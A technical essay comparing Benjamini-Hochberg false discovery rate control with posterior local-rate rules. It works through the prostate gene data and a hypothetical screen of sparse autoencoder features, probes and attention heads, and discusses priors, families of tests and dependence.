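The tail-area rate is the probability that a candidate is null given that its statistic is z or lower:

Fdr(z) = π₀F₀(z) / F(z),

where F₀(z) is the probability that a null candidate's statistic is z or lower, and F(z) is the same probability for a candidate of either kind. The upper tail, or both tails together, can be treated in the same way.

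The tail-area rate is the average of the local rates beyond the cut-off. To see this, weight the local rate at each point u below z by the density there, and divide by the total weight:

average = ∫ fdr(u) f(u) du / F(z).

By definition, fdr(u) f(u) equals π₀f₀(u), and integrating this up to z gives π₀F₀(z). The average local rate over statistics up to z is therefore π₀F₀(z)/F(z), which is Fdr(z). Local rates usually fall as statistics become more extreme, so the tail-area rate is usually lower than the local rate at the cut-off.

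The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure estimates the tail-area rate. F₀(z) is the one-sided p-value of a candidate with statistic z. F(z) is unknown, but the share of candidates at or beyond z estimates it, and for the k-th candidate in the list that share is k/m. Setting π₀ to 1 then gives

P_(k) / (k/m) = mP_(k)/k,

the last column of the table. So the procedure reports the longest list whose estimated tail-area probability of being null is at most α.

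This estimate uses evidence from all the candidates. In an example from *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (2010), 49 genes have a statistic above 3. Chance alone would produce about eight, so the estimated tail-area rate is about 17 per cent. If only ten genes had passed 3, the estimate would be 81 per cent, and a gene just above 3 would no longer be worth reporting, even though its own data would be the same.

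Setting π₀ to 1 makes the estimate too high by a factor of 1/π₀. This choice was partly a result of trouble getting published. Benjamini (2008), in *Comment*, a reply to Efron, recalls that early versions of the 1995 paper estimated π₀, but he and Hochberg couldn't get them published. Replacing the estimate with 1 made the elegant proof possible.

Storey's q-value method restores an estimate of π₀, the proportion of tests that are null. As Wen explains, p-values above a cutoff such as 0.5 come mostly from nulls, and about half of all null p-values should fall in that range. In the clot trial, four of the 15 p-values are above 0.5, which suggests about eight nulls and a π₀ of 8/15, or 0.53. Multiplying the last column by 0.53 brings the first nine outcomes under 5 per cent, which makes nine hits instead of four. Fifteen tests are too few for a reliable estimate, though. A more cautious version,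 which adds one to the count of large p-values, gives eight hits.

The posterior rule and Benjamini-Hochberg both estimate the tail-area rate, but they calculate it differently. If the null is "no effect" and candidates are independent, a candidate's posterior probability of being null is its local rate. The posterior rule's running average is then the average of local rates beyond a cut-off, which is a tail-area rate. Benjamini-Hochberg instead compares the number of candidates beyond the cut-off with the number expected by chance. Cai (2008), in *Comment*, another reply to Efron, describes exactly this posterior rule, from earlier work with Sun, using estimated local rates.

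Wen proved that the two estimates converge at every cut-off as the number of candidates grows, provided the model is correct, both methods use the correct π₀, and p-values and posterior probabilities rank the candidates in the same order. In Wen's simulations, the estimates agreed well with a thousand or more tests.

### The prostate data

Efron's main example compares the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy men. Each gene has a z-value, which should follow a standard normal distribution if the gene is null, meaning that it behaves the same in both groups. Efron estimated that 93 per cent of the genes were null, and estimated f by fitting a smooth curve to the histogram of z-values.

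At a target of 10 per cent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects 60 genes, 32 in the left tail and 28 in the right. Keeping every gene with an estimated local false discovery rate of at most 0.20 gives 51 genes, 25 on the left and 26 on the right. The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off is about 3.29 in either direction, while the local-rate cut-off is 3.39 on the left.

A local rate of 0.20 and an FDR of 0.10 give nearly the same cut-off in the gene data from *Size, Power and False Discovery Rates* (Efron, 2007). The 25 genes on the left have local rates ranging from 0.20 at the boundary to 0.01 for a z-value of −4.4. Their average is about 0.105, so the posterior rule at 10 per cent would stop close to that boundary. The local rate at a cut-off is roughly twice the tail-area rate in this dataset, but the ratio would be different in other data.

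Smoothing accounts for some of the remaining difference. Seventeen genes fall between 3.1 and 3.3, where about 2.7 nulls would be expected, so the raw estimate of the local rate is 0.16. The smoothed curve gives 0.24, just too high for these genes to pass.

Both lists leave out most of the real effects. If 7 per cent of the genes are non-null, that is about 422 genes, but most of them have z-values so close to zero that reporting them would mean reporting many nulls too. Efron expects that repeating the whole study would produce another list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first.

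### Where the two methods differ

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure guarantees that, for independent candidates with fixed true effects, the FDP averages at most α over repeated datasets. The posterior rule's proof could not provide this guarantee. However, the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee doesn't cover how many of today's 60 hits are false. A researcher who wants to know that needs posterior probabilities, which require a prior.

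When every candidate is null, the prior can lead the posterior rule to report many false hits. With a 50 per cent prior, the rule reported at least 128 hits from 10,000 nulls. If those nulls were independent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10 per cent would report nothing nine times out of ten.

Even here, the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee doesn't limit the FDP in the one screen in ten that reports hits, all of which are false. Benjamini and Hochberg considered controlling the average FDP among only the screens that report hits, but found that no procedure can, because this average is always 1 when every candidate is null.

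The Benjamini-Hochberg bound also holds for any number of independent candidates, while the results for estimated posteriors mostly concern what happens as that number grows. Abraham and colleagues showed that for fixed, strong and sparse effects, the averaging rule's FDR approaches its target slowly and from above, so it can somewhat exceed the target in a finite screen. They proved the same for a rule that thresholds tail-area rates under the same estimated prior, so the use of local rates doesn't cause the excess.

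The posterior rule needs a model, but it can find more real effects at the same error rate. Cai considers a mixture in which 80 per cent of candidates are null, 15 per cent have statistics centred on −3 and 5 per cent have statistics centred on 4. A statistic of −2.5 has a local rate of 0.21, while one of 2.8 has a local rate of 0.39, because real effects on the positive side are rarer and centred further out. Their two-sided p-values, 0.012 and 0.005, rank them the other way round. (Cai's illustration uses −2 and 3, but the two local rates printed there are swapped.) In all the mixtures Cai presents, ranking by local rate misses no more real effects than ranking by p-value, and often fewer.

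Requiring a minimum effect size can make a much bigger difference. Efron describes a population in which 90 per cent of true effects are scattered around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10 per cent are scattered around 2.5 with the same spread. Each statistic is the true effect plus standard normal noise, and only effects of at least 1.5 are interesting. No effect is exactly zero, so a test of "no effect" can't produce a false discovery, even though most candidates' true effects fall below 1.5.

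An analyst who knows this population can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each effect is below 1.5. About 360 in every 10,000 candidates have a statistic above 3. The probability that their effects are below 1.5 averages 9 per cent, so the posterior rule at 10 per cent would report at least these candidates.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can also test whether an effect exceeds 1.5, but the usual p-value for this test assumes an effect of exactly 1.5 under the null. To control the false discovery rate at 10 per cent, the procedure would then require a statistic above about 5.4, which only about five in 10,000 candidates reach. It is still valid, but it is overly strict because most uninteresting candidates have effects near zero. Interpretability researchers who want to ignore tiny effects therefore have a strong reason to prefer posterior probabilities, if they can estimate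 the distribution of effects well.

### Does a local rate ignore selection?

In his reply to Efron, Benjamini objects to using local rates to choose what to report. A local rate describes a candidate with one particular value of the statistic, and he writes that it "does not cater to the selection process". He argues that if a researcher reports every gene whose local rate is below some threshold, nobody knows the properties of the resulting set. Tail-area measures such as the FDR describe the whole set.

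This objection fails if the local rates are right. Picking the most promising candidates doesn't bias the calculation, because each local rate already accounts for the data used to pick them. The proof for the posterior rule covers any list chosen from the data, so a list with no local rate above 0.20 has an expected share of false hits of at most 0.20. The averaging rule bounds that share directly.

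Cai's reply also describes how the averaging rule performs over repeated studies. If the local rates are estimated well enough, the rule controls the expected number of false hits divided by the expected number of hits as the number of candidates grows. In the same limit, it misses no more real effects than a rule that uses the true distributions.

The objection is stronger when the local rates are estimates, because a candidate whose rate is underestimated is more likely to make the list. Benjamini points out that densities are hardest to estimate in the far tails, where the hits are. In Efron's simulation with 1,500 candidates, however, the extra error was small. At a z-value of 3, the standard error was about 8 per cent of the estimated value for the local rate, compared with 6 per cent for the tail-area rate. Those figures are for a known null distribution, and estimating it from the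 data makes both errors several times larger.

Benjamini also argues that tail-area measures are better suited to judging whether a result will replicate. A second study is unlikely to give a gene the same local rate, but one can ask whether the gene's result is at least as extreme as before. Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, disagrees that tail-area rates are more reproducible, since both kinds of rate depend on the study's power. The prostate data support Efron. Two studies could each produce a list of genes that is 90 per cent correct, and the lists could still share few genes, because each study would detect a different small part of the roughly 422 real effects.

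The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure shares a drawback with the posterior rule: strong candidates can carry weak ones onto the list. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, reran the simulations from the 1995 paper and found settings where the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept the FDR below 5 per cent, yet the last hit on the list was false more than 30 per cent of the time. They propose choosing the k that minimises

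P_(k) − ℓk/m,

where ℓ limits the chance that the last hit is false. Under the two-groups model with independent candidates, that chance is exactly π₀ℓ.

In the clot trial, this method with ℓ = 0.05 reports three outcomes and leaves out the reduction in deaths. Including it requires raising the cut-off from 0.0019 to 0.0095. If all 15 outcomes were null, an average of 0.11 of them would fall between those two values, so the one extra hit has an estimated 11 per cent chance of being false.

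Soloff and colleagues warn against using the same number to limit a list's FDR and each hit's chance of error. If a false hit does nine times as much harm as a true hit does good, a list with an FDR of 10 per cent has no net benefit. Anyone content with that FDR must therefore accept individual hits with a higher chance of error, perhaps 20 or 30 per cent.

In practice, the two sides of the dispute recommend similar approaches. Efron endorses Cai's suggestion to choose the list of hits with the tail-area rate and then use local rates to show how certain each hit is. Benjamini also accepts local rates as a guide to which selected genes to follow up. The posterior rule makes it easy to report how certain each hit is, because the probabilities that determine the list can be published next to the hits.

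## How would the rule be applied to thousands of features or probes?

No published interpretability study appears to have used the posterior rule. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv found none, though they would have missed a study that appeared only elsewhere. Interpretability researchers have controlled error rates in other ways. Guo and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, as did Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a version of that procedure for e-values, an alternative to p-values. Enkhbayar compared features with synthetic copies of them, and Carlson limited the chance of k or more false hits.

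The screen below is hypothetical, but it uses only standard tools.

### Stating the claim and the smallest effect

A researcher wants to know which of an SAE's 16,384 features respond to medical advice. The researcher collects 400 prompts that contain medical advice and 400 that don't.

A hit will mean that the feature fires (has an activation above zero) on a different share of the medical prompts than of the others. This is an association, and Guo and colleagues prove that this kind of data can't show in general what removing the feature would do. With natural prompts, we can observe how the output changes only along the directions in which activations vary, and removing a feature can move the activations in other directions.

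The researcher then picks the smallest difference worth reporting, δ, such as 5 percentage points. A p-value can't replace δ because it mixes the size of an effect with its variance and the sample size, a point *A Bayesian framework for multivariate differential analysis* makes about protein studies.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando filter by effect size as well as significance. They keep a feature only if its corrected p-value is below 0.001 and its observed effect passes several cut-offs, including a Cohen's d above 0.3. (Cohen's d is the difference between two group means, divided by the standard deviation within the groups.) But an observed effect can be larger than the true one. With 400 prompts in each group, an estimate of d has a standard error of about 0.07, so about 8 per cent of features with a true d of 0.2 would pass the 0.3 cut-off by chance. The posterior tail probability allows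 for this error because it is calculated for the true effect rather than the observed one.

### Keeping the data apart

The test prompts should not be used to build the candidate features or probes. Carlson requires the feature dictionary to be statistically independent of the texts under study, and recommends using an SAE that someone else has already trained on other data. This is mostly a precaution for SAEs, because their training doesn't use the labels. Probes are trained on the labels, so a probe's accuracy on its own training prompts is nearly worthless as evidence.

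The labels also have to be assigned without using the activations. By default, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's software clusters prompts by their activations and then tests which features differ between the clusters. These tests find differences even in pure noise, because the clustering has already grouped prompts with similar activations. In the hypothetical screen, people label the prompts by reading them.

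A third use of data comes after the screen, when someone describes what each hit responds to. The description needs testing on prompts that were not used to write it, and Carlson suggests holding back about 15 per cent of the texts for this.

### From tokens to a z-score

An SAE gives every feature an activation at every token, but the screen needs one number per feature for each prompt. Carlson records a 1 if the feature fires on any token and a 0 otherwise, ignoring the strength of the activation because researchers don't yet understand what it measures. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando keep the strength, using the last few tokens or an average, and apply a log transform to reduce the influence of extreme values. The choice changes the claim being tested, since a feature that fires only on a drug's name early in the prompt may count as active under one method and inactive under the other.

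The hypothetical screen uses Carlson's zeros and ones, which can mislead when prompts differ in length, because a longer prompt gives a feature more chances to fire. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with medicine and fires at random on one token in 500. It will fire at least once in about 10 per cent of 50-token prompts and 18 per cent of 100-token prompts. If the medical prompts are 100 tokens long and the others are 50, this feature gets a z-score of about 3.6, enough to make it a hit in the screen below.

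The researcher can match the two groups for length, or add length as a control in a regression, which Carlson's framework allows. Guo and colleagues are stricter and compare prompts only within sets that share the same task, answer and number of tokens. When they pooled the prompts, differences between these sets accounted for most of the typical probe coefficient.

The sampling unit is the prompt, so the screen has 800 observations however many tokens the prompts contain. (Treating tokens as independent observations would make the standard errors too small.)

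Suppose one feature fires on 80 of the 400 medical prompts and 40 of the others. The estimated effect is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 400 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.025,

so the z-score, the effect divided by its standard error, is 4.

This formula is unreliable for features that rarely fire, and large dictionaries have many of those. An exact test works better for them, but it can't produce strong evidence from a few prompts. A feature that never fires on the other prompts has to fire on at least 12 medical ones to match the evidence of a z-score of 3.42, the cut-off found below. The researcher can therefore drop any feature that fires on fewer than 12 of the 800 prompts. This filter doesn't bias the screen, because it ignores the labels. Enkhbayar used a much stricter filter that also ignores labels, and tested only the 512 features with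 the highest average activation. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all 16,384 features here pass.

### Fitting the prior

A common prior is the spike and slab. With probability π₀, the null share, a candidate's effect is exactly zero (the spike). Otherwise the effect comes from a wide distribution (the slab). Each candidate then gets what *Sparsity by Default* (2026) calls a posterior inclusion probability, the probability that its effect isn't zero.

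Suppose the null share is 0.98, so about 328 of the 16,384 features respond to medical advice. A null feature's z-score has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). Suppose also that the real effects, measured in standard errors, are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 9. With a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, a typical real effect is then around 7.5 percentage points in either direction. Measurement noise adds 1 to the variance, so the z-scores of features with real effects follow N(0, 10).

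In a real screen, the analyst estimates the null share and the spread of real effects from all the z-scores together. The prior is hierarchical in the sense that every feature helps estimate the distribution they share. The z-scores are quite informative about the null share. About 900 features should have z-scores beyond 2 in either direction if the null share is 0.98, compared with about 1,530 if it is 0.90.

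Many features will have some tiny correlation with any label, so an effect of exactly zero may be unrealistic. *Model Selection for SLOPE Models* (2026) describes a version in which the spike is a very narrow normal distribution instead of a single point, so null effects can differ slightly from zero.

### The posterior probabilities

Dividing the density of N(0, 10) by the density of N(0, 1) shows how much more probable a given z-score is under a real effect than under the null:

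f₁(z) / f₀(z) = (1/√10) × exp(0.45 z²).

At z = 4, this ratio is 424. The prior odds in favour of the null are 0.98 to 0.02, or 49 to 1. Dividing 49 by 424 gives posterior odds of 0.116 to 1, or a 0.10 probability that the null is true. This table shows the results of the same calculation for other values.

| z | f₁/f₀ | P(null), null share 0.98 | P(null), null share 0.90 | P(effect smaller than δ), null share 0.98 |
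|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 424 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.006 |

In this screen, a feature with a z-score of 3 is still probably null, even though its two-sided p-value is 0.0027. The decision at 3 depends heavily on the assumed share of null features, but at 5 almost any reasonable prior would lead to the same decision.

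The last column uses δ again. If the effect is real, its posterior (again in standard errors) is normal with mean 0.9z and variance 0.9. The prior shrinks the estimate by a tenth. For the feature at z = 4, the posterior mean is about 9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the effect has a 95 per cent chance of exceeding 5 points. Multiplying by the 90 per cent chance that the effect is real gives a posterior tail probability of 0.86.

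That column assumes a standard error of 2.5 points for every feature. A feature that fires less often has a smaller standard error, so 5 points is more standard errors from zero and the same z-score gives a lower tail probability. This is one reason to use each feature's estimate and standard error instead of its z-score alone.

### Applying the rule

The researcher sorts the features by their probability of being null, lowest first, and extends the list until the average of those probabilities reaches the target. With the point null (an effect of exactly zero), a null share of 0.98 and a target of 10 per cent, the list should end near a z-score of 3.42 in either direction. It would contain about 102 features, of which about 10 would be null. The weakest feature on the list would have a 45 per cent chance of being null. The list would leave out about 236 other features that do respond to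 medical advice. If the null is instead defined as an effect under 5 points, the list shrinks to about 95 features.

If the null share is 0.90, there are five times as many real effects, the cut-off falls to 2.84, and the list grows to about 670.

If the researcher assumes 0.90 when the truth is 0.98, the rule will report about 160 features, about 28 per cent of them null. Counting the features beyond 2 would reveal the mistake, since there would be about 900 instead of 1,530.

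### Probes and circuit components

The same steps work for other candidates once the researcher has settled what to measure.

| Candidate | Parameter | Null | Sampling unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Difference in how often it fires with and without the concept | Difference no larger than δ | Prompt |
| Probe | Accuracy on unseen prompts, minus a baseline | No more than δ above the baseline | Test prompt |
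| Circuit component | Average change in the output when the researcher ablates or patches it | Average change no larger than δ | Pair of clean and corrupted prompts |

Training one probe for each combination of 32 layers, five token positions and 100 concepts produces 16,000 candidates, about as many as in the feature screen. The researcher fits the probes on one set of prompts, tunes them on another, and scores them all on a third.

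The null share depends on the baseline. If the baseline is chance, the share might be close to zero, since even probes on an untrained network can beat chance. For a claim about learned structure, the baseline needs to be the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder comparisons, such as re-randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained checkpoint.

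Both probes should be tested on the same prompts, because pairing can make the comparison much more precise. Suppose that, on 800 prompts, the probe on the trained network is right 80 per cent of the time and the one on the random network 74 per cent. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the difference of 6 points has a standard error of 2.1 points and a z-score of 2.9. But suppose that on 10 per cent of prompts only the trained network's probe is right, on 4 per cent only the random network's probe is right, and on the rest they agree. The standard error of the average paired difference is then 1.3 points, and the z-score is 4.6.

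These standard errors treat the probe as fixed, but a probe fitted to different training prompts would have a somewhat different accuracy. A claim about a layer, rather than one particular probe, therefore requires refitting on several training samples. The prior also needs a different shape from the one for features, with the slab mostly above zero, because probes rarely do much worse than a sensible baseline. Because every probe for a concept uses the same test prompts, an unlucky set of prompts can shift many scores at once.

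A common intervention for circuits is activation patching, which *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines as replacing an activation in one run with an activation from another. The researcher patches a component on each pair of prompts, records the change in the output, and divides the average change by its standard error over pairs.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows why the choice of output matters. GPT-2 small got 0 per cent of a set of arithmetic questions right and 99.5 per cent of a set of word-copying questions. Its accuracy on arithmetic can't fall any further, and its accuracy on copying can stay the same even when the model becomes much less confident in its top answer. Huang therefore zeroed each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

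Huang picked the five heads with the largest drops on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. The average drop was 0.412 nats (units of the natural logarithm), equivalent to cutting the probability of the right word by about a third. Random sets of five heads averaged a drop of 0.029, and nine in ten fell between −0.033 and 0.113. With enough prompts, a null of exactly zero would make nearly every head a discovery, because zeroing an arbitrary head often has some effect. A δ of around 0.1 nats would make more sense here.

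For heads, as for features, the parameter should match the claim. To claim that heads serve copying in particular, a researcher should measure the drop on copying minus the drop on some other task. For the same five heads, the drop on copying exceeded the drop on arithmetic by only 0.139 nats. A random set of heads would match or beat that difference about 8 per cent of the time, or 27 per cent in a larger rerun. Even a convincing result would not show what the heads do. In the terms of *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, an ablation screen identifies causal targets without giving them a semantic role.

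Even correctly computed posterior probabilities can't correct a screen that makes the wrong intervention. Huang found existing code that was meant to zero one head but acted after the model had mixed the heads' outputs together. The code's estimated effects had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and none of its top five heads were in the correct top five.

The rule is also harder to apply to circuits, partly because ACDC, the algorithm that prunes a network edge by edge, measures each edge after deleting others, so an edge's effect depends on the order of the search. The posterior rule needs one well-defined effect per candidate, and the simplest way to get it is to measure every edge against the intact model.

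The number of candidates can also be too small or too large. If 2 per cent of 144 heads matter, that is about three heads, far too few to estimate the null share or the spread of real effects. The researcher would have to take a prior from similar screens and show how the list changes under other priors. For edges, direct ablation takes a separate run of the model for each one, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 and about a million in larger models.

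Many researchers therefore estimate effects from gradients, which takes much less compute. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared such estimates with full patching for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The top 20 heads overlapped by 95 per cent and the top 150 by 91 per cent, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. This is fairly good for a screen, because the hits come from the top of the ranking. It would still be sensible to remeasure the hits with full patching, since a posterior based on the gradient estimates leaves out their approximation error.

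### Which candidates form a family?

A family is a set of candidates that share an error target. Under the posterior rule, the researcher has to decide which candidates share a prior and which share a running average.

Suppose the researcher screens the same 16,384 features for a second concept, which many more of them respond to, so the null share is 0.90. Fitting a single prior to both sets of z-scores gives a null share of 0.94 and a cut-off of 3.04. The combined list has about 736 hits, and 10 per cent of them are null, as intended. But 6 per cent of the hits for the second concept are null, compared with 26 per cent of those for medical advice. Fitting a separate prior for each concept would give 775 hits in total, and 10 per cent of each concept's hits would be null.

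Separate priors are therefore better when groups of candidates plausibly differ and each group is large enough to support its own estimates. When groups are small, the null share can instead vary smoothly with a known property of the candidates. *Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates* (2026) does this for pairs of neurons that may fire in synchrony, using the distance between them and the similarity of their responses. In a language model, the property could be the layer or how often a feature fires.

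The choice of running average depends on how people will read the results. Morris and colleagues allow either a common cut-off for several factors or a separate one for each. Their mouse study used a single cut-off, which flagged 1,393 locations for the effect of the organ, 798 for the cell line and 594 for the interaction between them. The 5 per cent target applies to all 2,785 flags together, so a reader who cares only about the interaction needs the average for those 594.

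Interpretability studies also differ in which tests they group into one family. Guo and colleagues correct for multiple testing within each task. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applies a single Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all 95 of its confirmatory tests, and 63 remain significant.

Narrow families are risky when a study reports only those with hits. Suppose a study screens for 110 concepts, applying Benjamini-Hochberg at 10 per cent separately to each, and the model has features for only ten of them. If the tests are independent, about ten of the other 100 screens will still produce a hit. A table of "concepts found in the model" would then have about 20 entries, half of them false, even though each screen controlled its own false discovery rate at 10 per cent.

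Analysts also enlarge the family of tests when they try several methods and discard some. Suppose our researcher tries three ways of reducing tokens to one number (the maximum, the mean and the last token) and keeps the highest z-score for each feature. About 10 null features pass a cut-off of 3.42 in a single analysis. With three attempts, up to 30 would pass, depending on how closely the three versions agree. A model that assumes one z-score per feature doesn't account for the extra attempts.

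In circuit research, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists 18,480 defensible ways to analyse one well-known task in GPT-2 small, combining different search objectives, ablation methods, corrupted prompts, metrics, thresholds, prompt variants and random seeds. One objective failed to run, which left 15,840 analyses. In 52 per cent of these, the threshold rule admitted no circuit. A reader who sees only one successful analysis can't tell how many others the researcher tried first.

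The researcher can avoid the problem by choosing a single analysis in advance, or by treating every version of every candidate as a member of the family. Another option is to experiment freely on half of the prompts and run only the chosen analysis on the other half, but this weakens the evidence. A feature with a z-score of 4 on all 800 prompts would typically have a z-score of about 2.8 on 400, and its probability of being null would rise from 0.10 to about 0.81.

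## Does dependence between features break the guarantee?

The medical-advice screen calculated each feature's posterior probability from its own z-score, as if the other 16,383 features had no bearing on it. Features of a real model are related in many ways. If the posterior accounts for these relations, the expected FDP stays at or below the target. But the FDP of a single screen can differ from its expected value by much more than it would if the features were independent, and a prior fitted to correlated z-scores can be badly wrong.

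### Where the dependence comes from

The researcher tests every feature on the same 800 prompts, so one unlucky sample can affect many features at once. With new prompts for every feature, the errors in the z-scores would be independent, however closely related the features were. With shared prompts, the errors of two z-scores have about the same correlation as the firing of the two features across prompts in the same group. Two features that each fire on 10 per cent of prompts, and fire together on 5 per cent, have a correlation of

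(0.05 − 0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.44.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) face the same problem when they compare SAE dictionaries in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, because their estimates for different pairs of SAEs all come from one set of documents. They therefore treat the document as the sampling unit and calculate the uncertainty of all the estimates jointly.

Features fire together partly because they have common causes. A prompt's topic, language or length can influence thousands of features, and all the features at one layer are computed from the same activations. If the 400 medical prompts happen to include more questions than the other 400, every feature that responds to questions will tend to fire more on the medical prompts. Attention heads also share inputs, and a patching screen usually measures them all on the same pairs of prompts.

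SAE training also adds dependence, because it can split one concept across several latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. These latents fire on different tokens but often in the same prompts, so a screen that records whether a feature fires anywhere in a prompt will give them correlated z-scores. Their true effects are also likely to be similar, since a kind of text with heavy punctuation tends to contain more of all three marks.

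Many researchers look for related latents by comparing decoder directions, the directions that an SAE adds up to reconstruct the activations. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that when an SAE uses the wrong number of latents per input, its latents blend correlated underlying features, which makes their decoder directions overlap. *C²R* (2026) uses the cosine similarity of decoder directions to detect redundant latents.

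For a screen of associations, though, decoder similarity is a poor guide to dependence. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular ones and always fire together. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined pairs of latents with similar decoder directions and found that, on average across SAEs, 21.5 per cent fired at largely separate positions in the text. In another 15.3 per cent, one latent fired almost only where the other did.

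One of Zhang and Wang's pairs comes from an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations at places where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the score of the same target word by similar amounts, and the two changes in the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

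The amount of dependence depends as much on the measurement as on the dictionary. A token-level screen for association would get nearly separate evidence from these two latents, while a steering screen would in effect test one direction twice. In an ablation screen, removing an inactive latent changes nothing, so two latents that never fire together can't have similar effects on the same input.

The 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, and 800 prompts are far too few to estimate the full covariance matrix directly. Enkhbayar gives this as the reason for cutting the candidates to 512 before testing.

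### The expected share of false hits

The proof for the posterior rule adds up expected values, which doesn't require independence. Tang and Zhang (2007), in *Empirical Bayes methods for controlling the false discovery rate with dependent data*, also show that for any type of data, the running-average rule gives the longest list that meets the target, as long as the analyst knows the joint distribution of the data and the nulls.

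That condition is hard to meet, because each candidate's probability must account for the other candidates' results. In the medical-advice screen, a feature with a z-score of 4 has a 0.10 probability of being null. Suppose the researcher knows that a second feature is null, that its z-score is 3, and that the errors in the two z-scores have a correlation of 0.8. The second z-score is pure error, so the first probably contains an error of around 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the first feature is null, its z-score comes from a normal distribution with mean 2.4 and variance 0.36, which makes a value of 4 less surprising. Repeating the earlier calculation with this distribution raises the probability of a null from 0.10 to 0.89. If the second z-score had been −1, the first feature would almost certainly be real.

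Leaving out the other results makes some probabilities too high and others too low. Tang and Zhang point out that these errors average to zero across datasets. But a rule that picks the lowest probabilities tends to produce more hits in datasets where the errors are large, so the errors may not cancel among the hits.

Accounting for correlation can also increase power. Tang and Zhang simulated a sequence of 1,000 candidates, of which 900 were null and 100 had a true effect of 2. The correlation between errors was 0.6 for adjacent candidates and faded to zero after four steps. The target false discovery rate was 0.10. For the posterior rule, they calculated each candidate's probability from its own result and those of its two nearest neighbours on each side.

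| Method | Mean FDP | Standard deviation of the FDP | Mean number of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg, true null share | 0.11 | 0.10 | 13.5 |
| Posterior rule, all parameters known | 0.12 | 0.03 | 76.9 |
| Posterior rule, only the null share known | 0.10 | 0.09 | 34.4 |
| Posterior rule, all parameters estimated | 0.13 | 0.11 | 34.5 |

With the parameters known, the posterior rule found more than five times as many hits as Benjamini-Hochberg at nearly the same average FDP. Most of that advantage disappeared once the analyst had to estimate the parameters, and the FDP became about as variable as under Benjamini-Hochberg. The simulation also favors the posterior rule because the order of the candidates shows which ones are correlated, and SAE features have no such order.

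### How far one screen can stray

An expected FDP of 10 per cent is compatible with very different outcomes. To see how different, write q_i for the probability that hit i is null, and let N_i equal 1 if it is null and 0 otherwise, as before. The FDP is the sum of the N_i divided by R, the number of hits. Given the data, R is fixed, so the variance of the FDP is

Var(FDP | data) = (1/R²) × [ Σ q_i(1 − q_i) + 2 Σ Cov(N_i, N_j) ],

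where the second sum runs over all pairs of hits. The first sum is what remains if the hits are independent. The second is positive if hits tend to be null together, and it can easily dominate, because R hits form R(R − 1)/2 pairs.

If 200 hits each have a 0.10 probability of being null and are independent, the standard deviation of the FDP is √(0.09/200), or 0.02. If the hits instead fall into four independent blocks of 50, each either entirely real or entirely null, the FDP is the share of null blocks, and its standard deviation is √(0.09/4), or 0.15. One block might consist of features that respond to questions, which are all real or all null depending on whether questions are truly associated with medical advice.

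| Structure of the 200 hits | Expected FDP | Standard deviation | Chance that at least a quarter are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent hits | 0.10 | 0.02 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| 40 blocks of 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 10 blocks of 20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 7% |
| 4 blocks of 50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 34% |

With four blocks, the list of 200 contains no false hits about two times in three. Otherwise it contains at least 50, and the overall chance of 100 or more is 5 per cent. The running average is 0.10 in every case, so the researcher can't use it to tell which one applies.

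Correlation doesn't have to be this strong to matter. If every hit has the same q, and the average correlation between the N_i of two hits is r, the variance becomes

[q(1 − q)/R] × [1 + (R − 1)r].

For the 200 hits, an r of only 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.07, about the same as for 18 independent hits. Lengthening the list to 2,000 hits with the same r only lowers the standard deviation to 0.067, whereas it would be 0.007 if the hits were independent.

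A researcher with joint posterior samples can measure this spread by counting, in each sample, the hits whose effect is no larger than δ and dividing by R. With 2,000 samples, this gives 2,000 plausible values of the FDP. The method works only if the model lets effects vary together. Morris and colleagues sampled whole curves, so their samples include some of the dependence between neighbouring locations. The model for the medical-advice screen treats features separately, so simulations from it would show the small spread of independent hits even if the hits were dependent.

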